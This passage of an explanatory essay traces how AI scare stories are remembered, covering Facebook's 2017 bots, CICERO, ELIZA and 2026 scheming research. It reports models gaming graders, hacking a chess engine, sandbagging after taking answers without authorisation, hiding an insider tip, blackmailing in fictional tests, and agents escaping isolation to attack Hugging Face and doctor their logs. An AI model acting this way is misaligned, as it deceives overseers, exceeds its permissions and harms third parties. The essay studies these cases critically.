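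Hobbhahn has offered the kind of theory they found missing. He told Wiblin in a podcast interview that a sufficiently smart system with a goal its developers do not share should at least consider hiding that goal until it can act freely. That is a reason one might expect scheming, but an experiment would still have to show that a model has such a goal of its own. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, took a middle position in TIME, saying that results like Apollo's are fragile and "often wrong by 50%", but not usually by 90%.

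### What later experiments found

The early claim that has gained the most support is that training can teach models to put a good score ahead of what people want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3. The versions came from different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training.

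The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewarded finished tasks, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred finished tasks. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They put the claims in training documents because a model might recognize them as false in a prompt, or treat them as a test.

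| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The two copies differed only in the documents they had read, so those documents must have caused the gap. Summerfield and colleagues had asked for this kind of control. It also goes further than the work on CICERO, where researchers could count broken commitments but could not identify what led to each one.

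Before it read any documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers in tests of coding style, which had no moral stakes, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. The results do not apply directly to the public version of o3, because OpenAI gave that model safety training. Following the grader is also not the same as scheming. The model often wrote openly that it was choosing what the grader would reward, and the experiment did not test whether it pursued a high score for its own sake or for some further purpose.

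Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models played chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 8%, but this counted some unexpected moves as hacking when they may simply have been bad. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for o3. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On average, it shifted 86 percentage points towards what it believed the grader wanted, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Training it to cheat had apparently made it more responsive to graders in general.

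*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, OpenAI's report on joint work with Apollo, described "covert actions" by o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 in environments built to test for them. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The researchers used these actions as a stand-in for scheming, though a model could take one without having any long-term plan.

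Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues cite, describes a stranger example. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This resembles scheming more closely than the blackmail does, since the model tried to hide what it had done. But it is a single anecdote, and it came to light because the model wrote down its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found in its work on monitoring that this method of detection is becoming less reliable. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, two versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please them in 39% to 42%.

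The claim that all leading models will blackmail people to survive now looks weaker, mainly because o3, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick did so at low rates. Anthropic's researchers still make a narrower claim. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) says that models across the industry "sometimes" took such actions in fictional dilemmas. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, so the broader concern about how models behave as agents no longer depends on one test scenario about an affair.

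None of these experiments tested the claim behind the most frightening headlines, that a released model in ordinary use would secretly work to keep itself running. The 698 "scheming-related" incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected did come from ordinary use, but users had chosen which transcripts to post. To estimate how often models scheme, researchers would need a random sample of sessions.

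## What corrections changed and what is remembered

Accurate accounts of the Facebook bots were available by early August 2017, but the shutdown story kept returning on social media. In July 2021, USA Today checked it again and rated it "partly false". The rating was fair because the team had stopped some experiments but not the project.

### The shutdown outlived the panic

The 2017 corrections focused on Facebook's supposed motive for shutting down the bots, and many repeated the claim that it had shut them down. Constantino (2017), in *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart*, denied the scare in the headline but opened by reporting that the bots "have been shut down". eWeek's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* also tried to calm readers, but its headline repeated the shutdown claim.

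Scholars repeated the same version. The media historian Simone Natale opened *If software is narrative*, accepted for publication in 2018, with the Facebook story as an example of a trivial event that the press had turned into a moral panic. He gave the right motive but wrote that Facebook had "shut off the project". He cited McKay's careful correction in Gizmodo, where McKay had written that Facebook shut down "the conversation".

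People were still telling the story as fact nine years later. Tewari (2026), in *What Big Tech refused to learn from Bob and Alice*, a column for The New Indian Express, wrote that Facebook "had to shut down the duo". He explained why the bots drifted from English better than most reporters had in July 2017, writing that Facebook had rewarded them for their deals and not for their language, "so the English fell away". He then warned that competing AI companies are dropping the tests that "would have caught the next Bob and Alice". Facebook's researchers had noticed the drift during training and changed their method before they published, although his comparison implies that they missed something.

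Eleven days after Tewari's column, Qué!'s *Bob y Alice* (2026) promised Spanish readers the true story of the two AIs. The headline puts "switched off" in quotation marks, which suggests that the writer knew the shutdown was doubtful, but it also says that the bots endanger humanity today. The summary underneath describes the 2017 episode as a case of AI surprising people without doing anything extraordinary. Whoever wrote the headline and summary seems to have known about the correction but repeated the scare.

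Other writers remember the episode as a lesson about journalists. Writing about Moltbook in February 2026, Kahn listed some of the old headlines and the claim that Facebook had shut the bots down out of fear. He then wrote, "None of that was true", and explained that the researchers "simply adjusted the parameters". *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), an unsigned SmarterArticles blog post, gives a similar account, in which the team "reconfigured" a research run and the press turned an engineering detail into a frightening story.

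Both accounts are closer to the facts than Tewari's, but they leave out Lewis's admission that the team stopped some experiments because of the bots' language. Few people repeat what Lewis described, which is less dramatic than the story that Facebook shut down its bots and a little more awkward for the company than the story that it only changed some settings.

These retellings cannot show which version is more common, but they suggest that the corrections had some effect. Natale, Tewari and Kahn disagree about whether Facebook shut anything down, but none of them claims that the researchers panicked. The corrections had consistently rejected the claim of panic, which largely dropped out of these accounts, but had been inconsistent about the shutdown, which remained.

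### CICERO in surveys and teaching texts

Specialists could read about CICERO in the survey by Park and colleagues instead of relying on newspapers. They mostly took from it the North Sea exchange and its label, "premeditated deception", although Park and colleagues had not reported CICERO's plan when it made its promise to England.

Later work omits this uncertainty. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that CICERO "engaged in premeditated deception by planning fake alliances". This wording implies a habit, but their only example is the disputed promise to England. They also define deception as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs. By that definition, nobody can tell whether the promise was deceptive without knowing CICERO's plan at that moment. The passage cites Park and colleagues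 and Meta, but neither source gives the plan.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies the ways language models deceive, uses CICERO's "premeditated betrayals" to illustrate false commitments. It describes CICERO as promising to support its allies "while planning to attack them", and cites both Park and colleagues and Meta's 2022 paper. In the Meta paper, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they trained CICERO to match its messages to its plans and that it occasionally failed. That is evidence of some false promises, but not of premeditation.

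*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) gives the most elaborate account, claiming that CICERO "identified when trust was high and strategically misled opponents". The published design has no component for measuring trust. The same passage describes CICERO's messages as "optimized for persuasive communication", but the language model was never rewarded for winning, and the value filter only removed the worst drafts. The passage cites no source for either claim.

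It also calls CICERO's deception a case of goal misgeneralization, meaning that a program maximizes its score in ways its designers did not intend. That description better fits the 2017 drift of Facebook's bots. CICERO's planner broke alliances to do well at Diplomacy, the goal Meta had built it for.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* gives a more careful account. It acknowledges that Meta designed CICERO to be honest, but classifies the program as deceptive because of what it led other players to accept, regardless of its designers' intent. It then wrongly claims that deception was not "an anticipated outcome", so its rating scheme would not have flagged the project in advance. The same passage describes a filter that concealed CICERO's hostile plans. Meta's team may not have expected outright lies, but it did expect CICERO to hide its plans. The team built that filter on purpose,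 and Noam Brown told a reporter in 2022 that CICERO would leave out information about an attack.

None of these four passages cites the measurements by Wongkamjan and colleagues, although all four works appeared after June 2024. A student relying on them would learn that CICERO broke promises, but not that the people it played against broke them about twice as often per message.

Popular writing has moved further from the original research. *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%* (Cross, 2026) reports that CICERO "learned to make promises it never intended to keep" and warns companies that their contract-negotiating software runs the same risk. The page's summary attributes the discovery to "new research", although Park and colleagues released theirs three years earlier. The headline also turns one program into several "agents" and presents deception as the way they reached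 the top 10%. In later experiments, CICERO did about as well when it could say very little, which counts against that explanation.

Specialists also remember a simplified version of the CICERO story, but it was simplified differently from the public's version of the Facebook bots story. Reporters in 2017 added events that had not happened, whereas academic writers mostly repeated a published judgement about CICERO and left out the reasons for doubting it. Park and colleagues had argued for the word "premeditated", but later works used it as a plain description of what CICERO did. The form of these works probably encourages this. Survey writers need a one-sentence example, such as "promised support while planning to attack", and an explanation of how CICERO recalculated its plans would be too long.

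Four passages are too few to show how common this is. To find out, someone could collect every paper that cites Park and colleagues on CICERO and count how many mention that CICERO's plans changed, or that anyone later compared it with human players.

### How ELIZA acquired two reputations

Natale's article is mainly about ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT between 1964 and 1966 and which many people consider the first chatbot. The article also offers a way to understand why explanations fail to settle scare stories about AI.

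ELIZA followed simple rules. It looked for a keyword in what the user typed, broke the sentence into pieces, and put them back together with changes such as "you" for "I". When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA answered, "Your boyfriend made you come here." If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Its best-known version played the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' remarks back to them, so it could keep a conversation going while adding almost nothing.

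Weizenbaum wanted ELIZA to show that a computer can look intelligent without being intelligent. In the 1966 paper that introduced the program, he explained how it worked and predicted that once people understand a program, "its magic crumbles away". His explanation was available from the beginning, whereas the Facebook researchers' account reached most readers after the scare had spread.

Natale describes two stories about ELIZA that developed side by side. In one, which Weizenbaum encouraged, ELIZA is proof that people are easily fooled, and in the other it is proof that machines are learning to think. Some people compared it to HAL, the talking computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The psychologist Kenneth Colby built a similar program and hoped that a computer system could treat "several hundred patients an hour", an idea that appalled Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum tried to correct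 the second story, even redesigning ELIZA to reveal its misunderstandings to users, but the story continued.

Natale borrows the term "pasteurisation" for the way people drop the details of such stories that do not fit, leaving a short, stable version. His best example comes from the sceptics' side. Weizenbaum's secretary knew how ELIZA worked, but she once asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Writers have often retold this to show that the program fooled people. The popular version leaves out another possibility, raised by the sociologist Sherry Turkle, that users who know better choose to keep up the illusion because they enjoy it.

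This fits the Facebook story well. The tale of a secret language and the tale of hysterical journalists are both short and leave out the stopped experiments. It also fits the North Sea exchange, which is remembered as a single act of treachery although it was a series of messages with an uncertain plan behind them. Natale's remark about Facebook's "project" is a small example of the process he describes.

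His account is less useful for predicting which version of a story will prevail. It covers one program, ELIZA, in detail and follows what people wrote about it, which may differ from what most people believed. It still gives a reason to doubt that a clearer explanation from Facebook in June 2017 would have prevented the July headlines.

### How far the experiments apply

Many people who saw the Facebook headlines probably never saw a correction, and a columnist who looked the story up in 2026 could easily have found only the original reports. The continued influence effect isn't needed to explain why such people repeat the shutdown story, since the warehouse-fire experiment tests for that effect in volunteers who have all seen the correction.

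The effect better fits someone like Natale, who had read a correction and cited it, but the match is still poor. The correction in the warehouse experiment completely withdraws the false explanation, whereas McKay told his readers that Facebook had shut something down, but for a different reason. Someone who read the 2017 corrections and came away believing in a shutdown may have remembered them quite accurately.

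Research on health news applies more closely to the CICERO coverage than to the Facebook story. Bratton and colleagues found that news stories were far more likely to exaggerate when the press release had exaggerated, and the release for Park's survey contained the "master of deception" phrase that spread in May 2024. Facebook's announcement mentioned the bots' "own language" but not the shutdown, so company publicity can't account for that part of the story.

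Bratton and colleagues could check a press release against its study, because a release that claims a cause is exaggerating if the study found only a correlation. No equally clear test can show whether a program is a "master" of anything. Press releases also can't explain the wording in the textbooks and taxonomies, since "premeditated" was already in the survey itself.

The method that Cheng and colleagues used to measure humanlike framing would probably detect it in PC Gamer's report that the bots had "grown fed up" with English. It would be less likely to detect it in "Facebook shuts down AI", which describes people acting on a machine. Yet the second phrase misled readers more. To measure that kind of error, researchers would have to check whether each article correctly reported the event, its date and the motive behind it, then do the same for articles published years later.

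### When a similar story is true

People who remember that the 2017 scare was false may dismiss a similar report that is true, such as one that appeared in 2026.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents found a message board that nobody had meant them to use and began to coordinate. According to Tewari, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, counted around 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages in a week. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one and reached private data. OpenAI had loosened the agents' safeguards for the test. It concluded that training had inadvertently rewarded its models for cheating and talking to one another.

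Santos Paulo (2026), in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*, told this story for BBC Science Focus in a style like that of the Facebook coverage. "A community was born," she wrote, and the agents had a "grand plan" and "would stop at nothing". She also reported that the agents had tried to edit their activity logs to look as if they had followed the rules. Her opening account does not mention the loosened safeguards. Readers who had learned from Facebook and Moltbook to distrust such articles would have been right to doubt the phrase "stop at nothing", but the attack was real.

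Remembering the wrong explanation can also mislead. In September 2026 the company Emergence reported that AI agents in simulated towns had invented their own phrases. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) gives two examples. "Cold hands" came to mean independent reviewers, and "the ledger remembers" meant that past actions would count against you. SmarterArticles reported that, early in the experiment, human reviewers could not follow about 55% of the messages from agents built on Google's Gemini models, compared with about 20% of those from agents built on DeepSeek's models.

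Baronchelli, who has spent about 20 years studying how groups arrive at shared words, points out that nobody had rewarded these agents for inventing expressions or told them to. One agent used a phrase and others copied it. The explanation for the 2017 story, that the rewards ignored English, therefore does not seem to apply here. People who learn what the phrases mean can also follow many of the sentences, unlike "balls have zero to me". Baronchelli found the results exciting, but was concerned about what such conventions might help a group of agents to do.

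These writers knew about an earlier false alarm but did not dismiss the newer claims. SmarterArticles recommended "interest rather than alarm" about the Emergence findings, mainly because the company had not yet released the full transcripts. It still argued that agents whose messages people can read but not understand are a serious problem. Summerfield and colleagues based their criticism of scheming research on the failure of ape-language research, but they accept that models can deceive when told to and that some evidence shows them doing so unprompted. They describe a test in which a model managing a stock portfolio was under pressure to perform and received an insider tip. When its manager later asked about the trade, the model sometimes hid the tip, after reasoning that it could not admit to using it.

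These people write about AI professionally or as a serious interest, and casual readers might react differently. None of them measured whether remembering a debunked story makes people doubt a sound one. An experiment could test this by giving some volunteers an account of the 2017 mistake and others an article on an unrelated subject. Both groups would then judge a true report, such as one about the attack on Hugging Face, and a false one, such as the story about a Moltbook post that did not exist. Reading about the mistake would have improved the first group's judgment if they believed only the false report less than the second group did, but it would only have made them more skeptical if they believed both reports less by the same amount.
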